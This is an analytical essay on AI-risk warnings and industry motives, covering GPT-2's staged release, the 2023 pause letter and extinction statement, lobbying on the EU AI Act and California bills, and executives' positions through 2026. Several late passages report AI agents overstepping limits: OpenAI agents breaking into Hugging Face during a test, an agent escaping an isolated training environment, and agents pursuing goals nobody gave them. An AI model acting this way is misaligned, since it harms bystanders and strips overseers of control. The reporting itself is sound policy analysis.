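Most of what the public knows about those months comes from OpenAI and its research partners, chiefly through *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people found GPT-2's text credible. They gave the model the start of a real New York Times article, had it write 20 continuations, and showed people the three or four most readable. Readers found the articles credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger models, which was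 statistically similar to real articles.

Hand-picking outputs makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with an automated process. OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for the three models, from smallest to largest. Some readers explained away errors they noticed because the story sounded plausible. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. That was reasonable, but the same scores imply that the bigger increase in risk had come with the August release of the middle model.

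Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, further trained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone outside the study had attempted it.

OpenAI looked for attempts to misuse GPT-2 by monitoring forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and no sign that they had written code. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If they were right, OpenAI's warning had brought the model to the attention of some of the people it was worried about. They conceded that less skilled users were a less immediate threat than OpenAI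 had thought, but said that public forums could reveal little about governments and sophisticated criminals.

OpenAI estimated in August that a practical detector of synthetic text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The one it released in November caught about 95% of text from the largest model. So the lack of observed misuse was not due to reliable defences.

### What it cost to copy

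Staged release could work only until someone else published an equivalent model. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated that copying GPT-2 would mean renting 80 graphics processors for a month at a cost of about $50,000, which trial and error might double. That cost would stop a small organisation but not a government that wanted to influence an election, and Howard thought such a government was the most likely serious abuser.

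By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, follows several replication attempts. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours on a copy, using free computing from Google, and announced in June that he would publish it. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called him to explain the risks. Leahy still planned to go ahead, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His model was much weaker than the original. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University did publish a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done.

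Shevlane estimated the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000 and judged the staged release a "partial success." Because of it, a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. Several other laboratories voluntarily held back their own models during that time.

### Publicity or rehearsal

Many academics in language processing thought withholding the model was a stunt. As Howard summarised their view, the model was nothing special and OpenAI could only be hiding it to get attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce its work. Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, saying it had done good research, made the research seem bigger by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

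Shevlane has a good explanation for this reaction. A new and powerful capability is grounds for both concern and scientific credit, so a laboratory can hardly claim that its model poses a new risk without also seeming to boast. University researchers already resented how well companies marketed their papers. On this account, even a sincere warning can promote the model, and Leahy's story supports this. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "something magical, something scary," which was part of why he wanted to copy it.

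The evidence of promotional intent is weaker. OpenAI benefited from the attention, and it ended both its February and November posts by mentioning that it was hiring. But a senior staff member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described other motives. Colleagues had been alarmed by samples of fake news, and some people had urged OpenAI not to release the model before the US elections of November 2018. Staff also saw the decision as "a symbolic thing," a chance to depart from usual practice. When a Google post in January mentioned generating long, realistic articles, they wanted to frame the debate before anyone else did, which is a wish for influence more than for sales. Cameron was recalling the decision later, however, and had an interest in making it look principled.

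Another objection was that secrecy prevented independent checking. Rowan Zellers, who led work on a similar model called Grover, thought withholding GPT-2 was the greatest danger, because researchers needed to study the model to develop defences against it. He gave full versions of Grover to researchers who emailed him. OpenAI shared its larger models with selected partners, including four research institutions, under negotiated terms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, since auditors chosen by a company may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results.

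The academics' first complaint was that GPT-2 was nothing special, in which case withholding it was pointless but did little harm. Zellers, by contrast, wanted access because such models could be dangerous.

Defenders of the decision could support it without believing that GPT-2 was dangerous. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, told Leahy that releasing his copy would probably do little direct harm, but valued the staged release as early practice for much more powerful systems. Cameron similarly said that laboratories had to start changing their habits while caution would still "seem like a big joke," or they would not be ready when it mattered. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the engineer Chip Huyen doubted that delaying the release of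 such an easily copied model had been useful, but thought it might set a precedent.

The evidence from 2019 gives little support to the claim that the full GPT-2 posed a serious immediate danger. The case for trying out release norms early is separate, because it rests on what later models might do. The downside of the trial was small, since some researchers only had to wait nine months for the full model. A weak model is in some ways the best one to practise on, because mistakes do little harm.

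Withholding a model as practice has a drawback if the public mistakes it for a response to an emergency. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, but it also gave the danger of misuse as the reason, which was the part most people heard. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had held back Grover, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

Staged release had mixed success as a precedent. Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some researchers still recommended it and others disputed it. When Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator in 2022, the model leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

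### A cautionary tale

In November 2019, soon after OpenAI released the full model, Slashdot's readers asked whether it was as scary as claimed or "just a marketing gimmick." People who doubted later warnings could tell a simple story in which a company called its program too dangerous, released it anyway, and nothing much happened. Even people who had been involved disagreed about what the episode meant. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its safety history, Fortune reported. Critics brought up GPT-2 again in June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model.

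Unlike the boy who cried wolf, who knew there was no wolf, OpenAI wrote that it was unsure. Clark, who had since joined Anthropic, still thought in 2024 that OpenAI had been partly right. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quoted Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. Willison noted that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 by then.

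Clark's defence is fair, but it makes the warning harder to prove wrong, because any harm that language models eventually do can count in its favour. The 2019 post could be tested where it described particular kinds of misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI looked for them and reported finding very little.

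## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of shaping regulation

In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, warnings about AI reached far more people than the GPT-2 announcement had. In March, researchers and businesspeople signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their work. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system, and two weeks later hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Critics replied that the industry wanted to distract people from harm it was already doing, or to obtain rules that suited it. The companies' later requests to legislators, both public and private, give some evidence on the second charge.

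### Three warnings and their signers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the March letter, usually called the pause letter. Its signers wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Companies could keep selling their existing systems during the pause.

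More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. A pause that stopped only models larger than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back and given smaller competitors time to catch up. Musk launched his own competitor, xAI, a few months later. Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, also signed. As a university professor, he had much less to gain from a pause.

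The Future of Life Institute expected people to accuse it of fuelling hype, and responded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that many leading scientists thought AGI was achievable and that commercial laboratories were openly trying to build it, though it conceded that it might be wrong. This is a clear case of the shared premise, since the institute cited the companies' ambitions as a reason to worry about them. It also gave reasons that did not depend on AGI. For example, researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant for designing drugs could propose new biochemical weapons.

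Altman's testimony on 16 May was more specific. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) suggested licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities." At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them," according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Altman proposed a new agency to grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. He said the threshold could be an amount of computing power, but he preferred to base it on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to spare start-ups and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not have "what these models are capable of today" in mind.

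Altman said less about catastrophe than one might expect if he were trying to frighten senators. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," and suggested that Altman might have meant jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature." Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic who was also testifying, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might do "significant harm to the world," but did not mention extinction.

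The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, asked instead for rules on particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and did not think a new agency was necessary. She also urged senators to hold companies accountable for the harm they were already causing. Many critics of extinction warnings want much the same thing, but it also suited IBM, because IBM sells AI to other businesses and rules on uses would fall partly on those customers.

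On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the shortest of the three warnings. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called for making the prevention of human extinction by AI a "global priority," on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter, as well as senior executives at Microsoft and Google. Many other signers had no AI company to promote. They included a former United Nations disarmament chief, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, researchers at Chinese universities and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month.

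The executives risked little by signing. The pause would have delayed their next models, and the agency Altman proposed could in principle have put OpenAI out of business, but the extinction statement committed them to no particular action. People who would disagree about any actual law could all sign a sentence that general. The statement is therefore good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but it reveals little about what any signer wanted from governments.

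### The statement reaches Brussels

Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, which proposes European Union law, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. She said there was "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology responsibly (von der Leyen, 2023). She asked legislators to adopt the AI Act, the EU's broad law on AI, as soon as possible, and proposed an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. She also spoke approvingly of voluntary rules that seven American companies had accepted. In the same passage, she announced that AI start-ups would be able to train their models on Europe's public supercomputers.

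A warning of extinction thus introduced a programme of both more rules for AI and more computing power for the companies building it. The warning probably didn't cause much of this, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement. But it may have added urgency, and it let her present European legislation as an answer to a danger that the developers themselves had acknowledged.

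### The distraction argument

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote one of the best versions of the distraction argument for the magazine Undark soon after the statement appeared. He knew many of the signers and thought most were sincere, but he argued that companies would benefit if extinction took up more of the limited money and attention available. AI systems already make errors, discriminate, assist surveillance, displace workers and use a lot of energy, and fixing those problems costs companies money. He predicted that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. He also noted that the signers had used the word "priority," which implies that something else must wait.

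He also thought that "doomsaying is great marketing," because it made businesses and governments afraid of being left behind. The distraction argument does not depend on this claim.

The weak point is Calo's prediction that action against extinction would cost companies little. That was a reasonable guess about a statement that proposed no specific measures, but a moratorium or a licensing agency would have cost them a good deal. Concern about extinction and concern about present harms may also rise together. The Future of Life Institute said that it supported the AI Act and work on discrimination, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* quoted the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as wanting action on both immediate and future risks, though such assurances are easy to give. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether warnings of catastrophe reduce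 concern about present harms.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful, and decided to ask for more research. This let them argue for decades that nobody knew enough to justify regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies get the same delay by describing a much larger harm that later products might do, rather than by casting doubt on the harm their products do now. Present problems then look small, and the companies look like the only people able to control what they have made.

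He has some evidence for this. He writes that official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society, but by September 2023 von der Leyen was quoting a sentence about extinction. He adds that no executive who signed the pause letter went on to pause. That counts against their sincerity, although they had asked all the leading laboratories to pause together, and a company that stopped alone would only have fallen behind.

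His account of the speech is less reliable. He reports that von der Leyen quoted the statement and praised voluntary rules seconds later, but he leaves out that in between she asked legislators to adopt the AI Act quickly. He also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it. These mistakes make the story look more like an industry plan, though Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret meeting.

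The tobacco comparison fits the delay of regulation better than it fits the companies' motives. A rule that applies only to future systems leaves present ones alone, much as a request for further studies left cigarettes alone. But cigarette makers insisted that their product might be safe, whereas a company that says its product might kill everyone invites a ban. Kayser-Bril acknowledges that this is unusual, since even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster. Most executives of large technology companies have also preferred reassurance to warnings of extinction, which is surprising if such warnings serve their companies' interests so well.

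### Licences as a moat

The argument that regulation would give large AI companies an advantage starts from competition. A May 2023 article in The Conversation pointed out that researchers had published almost everything needed to build a system like ChatGPT, so rivals could copy it and free versions would soon follow. A memo apparently leaked from Google read, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." A moat is anything that protects a company from competitors, and a government could provide one by requiring a licence that only large companies could afford. Mostaque, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, called licences "a kinda moat."

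Marcus raised the same danger at the Senate hearing, telling senators that a badly designed system would keep out small companies while achieving little for safety. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry comes to control the rules that were supposed to restrain it. Altman had just said that regulation should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Yet when Senator Cory Booker asked him about the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman saw a benefit as well as a danger, since there would be fewer developers to watch closely. This would make a regulator's job easier, but a company hoping to remain one of the few would also have an interest in senators seeing it as a benefit.

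Other critics think companies want rules for future AI so that nobody regulates what they sell today. This fits Altman's answer to Hirono, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that he wanted licensing to keep out competitors. A licence keeps small rivals out only if it covers models they can build, whereas sparing today's products requires a threshold above those products. Altman asked for a high threshold. Licensing could still keep out competitors years later, once newcomers' models reached the threshold and the established companies already had their licences.

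### What companies wanted in Europe

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and "high-risk" systems must meet strict requirements on matters such as transparency and human oversight. European officials had to decide how to classify general-purpose systems, since the same model can write a poem or sort job applications. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) shows what OpenAI wanted, using documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission.

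In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," although customers might put it to high-risk uses. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, and asked for exceptions for modest tasks such as drafting job descriptions. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said OpenAI had got what it asked for.

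The change may have had other causes too, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar ones. OpenAI said that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the shorter list. It wrote the paper before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so the two don't show it taking different positions in public and in private at the same time. But in the month of the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act. He soon withdrew the remark. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, pointed out the inconsistency. He said OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

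OpenAI was one of many companies that lobbied on the EU's AI Act. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, describes how large technology companies tried to move the act's obligations onto "downstream deployers," the businesses that build products on top of a model. The group says that 86% of the meetings senior Commission officials held about the act in 2023 were with corporate interests, though that share doesn't measure influence. It also says Meta sent governments 134 pages of proposed changes. Social Europe reported that 150 European companies complained in a letter that the act would harm Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty."

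The pattern continued with the voluntary code of practice that the EU drew up to help model makers comply. Meta called an early 2025 draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

Throughout, the companies based their arguments on innovation, competitiveness and their own safety measures, and rarely on the risk of extinction. This fits poorly with the theory that they frightened governments into protecting them with strict rules, since they mostly wanted weaker ones. The European record better supports the narrower charge that OpenAI welcomed regulation of future models while resisting it for the models it was selling.

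### SB 1047 and the law that followed

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was a more direct test because it dealt with catastrophic harm from future models. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

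OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although a company that wanted rules for future systems, with exemptions for small competitors, should have liked much of it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of California. The first argument is consistent with Altman's testimony to Congress, but the bill was milder than what he had requested, because it did not require licences. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then said the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his company.

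Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, saying they were defending start-ups and open-source developers, although few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model. Their stronger argument was that start-ups build on large models that other companies publish, and might lose access to them if publishing became legally risky. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. IBM had raised a similar objection in the Senate.

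A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or agreed to federal testing.

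Judged by this conduct, the charge of seeking regulatory advantage applies differently to the two companies. OpenAI's support for regulation weakened as legislators wrote actual laws, which suggests that its early requests were partly for show or that it changed its mind. Anthropic backed SB 53, which applied to Anthropic itself. That counts in its favour, though it had to change little to comply because it already published the kind of plan the law requires. Neither company was demanding strict licensing by then.

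### Sacks and Clark

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear." Six years earlier, as OpenAI's policy director, Clark had telephoned Leahy about GPT-2. He now wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Altman had told senators that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature, but Clark wrote that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media). He wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to the public's worries.

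David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, responded the next day. In a post quoted in Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a defence of the company the following week.

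Sacks did not name a law that gave Anthropic an advantage, and SB 53 is a poor candidate because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every start-up. A better argument would have been that complying with different laws in many states is too much for small companies, even if each law is reasonable. But that argument supports a single national law, and it doesn't depend on whether Clark was really afraid.

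Sacks had interests of his own, because he came from an industry that invests in start-ups and served an administration that opposed state regulation of AI. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety talk is a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists," who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

The accusation was more than two years old by then. Marcus, who warned of regulatory capture in 2023, wanted an agency to review AI systems before their release, and Calo, who doubted the industry's motives, wanted "meaningful guardrails" against the harms that AI was already causing. Others, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used similar arguments to defend open-source models, which Meta was giving away. By late 2024 the Republican politicians JD Vance and Ted Cruz had adopted versions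 of the accusation. People with opposing views on regulation could easily use the argument because it concerns only the motives of the people giving the warning. Someone who accepts it can conclude that governments should regulate present harms more strictly, as Calo did, or that states should regulate AI less, as Sacks did.

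## Which technology executives warn of extinction, and which do not

Sacks, Calo and LeCun wanted different things from governments, but each argued that warnings of catastrophe served the interests of AI companies. The public record of technology executives offers a way to test the promotional intent version of this argument, which holds that companies warn in order to sell products or raise money. If that is true, their warnings are a kind of advertising. Companies tend to copy advertising that works, so firms that sell AI should converge on warnings of catastrophe. Executives should warn most when they are raising money, and people with nothing to sell should seldom warn.

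These predictions are rough. Fear might attract a company's investors but repel its customers, so its chief executive might warn one year and reassure the next. But if promotional intent is compatible with any pattern of statements, the pattern cannot be evidence for it.

### The largest firms before 2025

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared what leaders of the world's most valuable technology firms had said about extinction from AI. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and the AI boom had enriched several of them. The market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction helped these firms, their executives should have promoted it the most. He found only one current leader of such a firm, Elon Musk, who had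 explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence.

Most of the others were reassuring or silent. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2024 that AI's benefits would astound everyone, and did not mention extinction. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about the subject in 2023, he called for regulation without answering the question. Google's Sundar Pichai came closer to a warning that year, when he said the downside was that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

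Executives may believe things they don't say, so Lovely also looked for private remarks. The most useful one comes from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want legislators to think companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. He seems to have thought such warnings were bad for business.

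These firms sell different things, which weakens the comparison. Amazon and Apple earned most of their money from products unrelated to superintelligence, so talk of an apocalypse could bring them little except trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe that future models would be worth far more than present ones, and fear might have helped with that. Meta is a fairer comparison because it also trains large models, and Zuckerberg dismissed the danger. So by the end of 2024, the prediction that firms would converge had failed for the industry as a whole. It held at most for a few specialised laboratories, some of whose founders had worried about the danger before they had a company.

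### Agreement in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Four days later, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) described where the main executives stood. Several had moved a long way from their earlier positions.

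| Executive | By the end of 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed the 2023 extinction statement, later wrote a hopeful essay | Called for slower development |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Signed the statement, later said he did not expect extinction | Supported slower development and proposed limits |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the statement | Agreed with the direction of Amodei's plan |
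| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | Had warned of extinction for a decade | Wrote that "Dario is right" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Compared AI to a microwave oven | Put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% |

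This looks more like the agreement we would expect if the warnings were meant as promotion, but there are other explanations. That summer a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test. People who sincerely fear losing control of AI would probably speak up after an event like that. The executives also agreed on less than the headlines implied, and neither Nadella nor Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, was predicting extinction. Nadella said that AI was not worth pursuing unless it stayed under human control, but he objected to letting "a handful of entities" run the effort. Suleyman shared the goal of safety but thought Anthropic increased the risks by treating Claude too much like a person.

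A company in the lead also gives up little in a coordinated slowdown, since nobody can overtake it while everyone goes slowly. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He meant this as a reason for companies to agree, and it probably is one, but it also means we can infer little from a company's agreement about how worried it is.

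Huang, by contrast, distrusted the motives behind the executives' warnings. In a television interview quoted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* (Hong, 2026), he said that such warnings made no sense to him coming from the people who were giving them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons," though he added that he did not know what their motives were. This inference is weak because the executives may be speaking out of real fear.

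The same interviewers could have asked about Huang's motives. As Hong pointed out, Nvidia sells more chips if AI development goes at full speed. A week after the interview, the company released software and hardware for stopping AI agents that exceed their authority, and said the system could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. So Nvidia was using the fear of rogue agents to sell a product while its chief executive dismissed fears of extinction. Smaller dangers may be better for sales because a supplier can offer a remedy for them.

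Huang has consistently held that a company should slow down when its own product is unsafe, and that nobody else should force it to. His interview is therefore compatible with his remark a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, although Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presented the interview as a hardening of his position.

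Zuckerberg's position was similar. He argued that laboratories already have a strong incentive to make agents behave, because people will not want agents that disobey them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This argument works best for failures that hurt customers. A bystander, as Hugging Face was in OpenAI's test, cannot put pressure on the company by switching to a competitor. Zuckerberg's other argument, that companies face large legal liability, covers bystanders better, provided that the company survives and can pay damages.

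### Altman, from 2015 to the proposal for limits

Altman's statements about AI risk became milder as OpenAI grew richer. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote in a blog post that Senator Blumenthal later quoted to him that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. That June he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world," but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age," named only one specific drawback of AI, disruption to jobs.

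The prediction about fundraising implies the opposite, because OpenAI raised far more money in 2023 and 2024 than in 2015. A cynic might say that warnings helped a new nonprofit attract researchers and donors, but became a burden once legislators were drafting bills such as SB 1047. Lovely offered a milder explanation, that growing companies have to answer to investors, lawyers and regulators, and he acknowledged that Altman might have changed his mind. Public statements alone cannot show which explanation is right.

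Altman's emphasis kept shifting in 2026. In April he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) about widespread flourishing and warned that a small group might hold too much power. In June *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which he wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to electricity reaching a rural town in the 1920s. By late summer Altman was also talking about AI escaping human control, in a podcast interview covered in TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. TechRadar reported that people took his comments about a few dominant players as a reference to Amodei, so a warning may also be a way to criticise a competitor.

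On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

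Limits of this kind need a measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ." Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so laboratories could limit ability by agreeing not to go below a certain score. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and different laboratories can measure it on the same text. But it does not directly measure danger, since two models that predict text equally well can differ in how skilfully they use software tools and whether they follow instructions.

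Part of the idea dated from 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called for public oversight of superintelligence that year but warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar." The 2026 proposal could affect OpenAI's own models sooner, because people may lose the ability to monitor a model well before it becomes superintelligent. OpenAI had also called for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop."

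The proposal is so far only weak evidence that Altman and Brockman are sincere, because they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to those that did not. They also reported that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. The pause is better evidence, although a company that has just lost control of an agent has ordinary reasons to stop and check its systems.

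Brockman had been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI raised this in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026), though he praised some of OpenAI's policy ideas as concrete and useful. If Brockman wants enforceable limits, donating to candidates who would enact them would be convincing evidence of it.

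### Amodei's changes of emphasis

Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since at least 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, but his public emphasis has changed several times. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace," a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer." Anthropic was trying to raise a lot of money at the time, so the essay's hopefulness would be surprising if executives warn of extinction to attract investment.

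In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 38-page essay warning of civilisation-scale damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted its claim that humanity would soon receive "almost unimaginable power." Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter," which describes a threat but could also describe the product. Quartz's writer thought the essay read partly as a positioning statement.

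In his September essay, Amodei moved from warning to asking for a slowdown. He had not signed the 2023 pause letter, and he wrote that a pause had made little sense then because the models were too weak to learn much from. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue goals nobody had given them. Both reasons refer to recent events that others can examine, so the change looks less arbitrary. But the essay begins by predicting cures for most major diseases within five to ten years.

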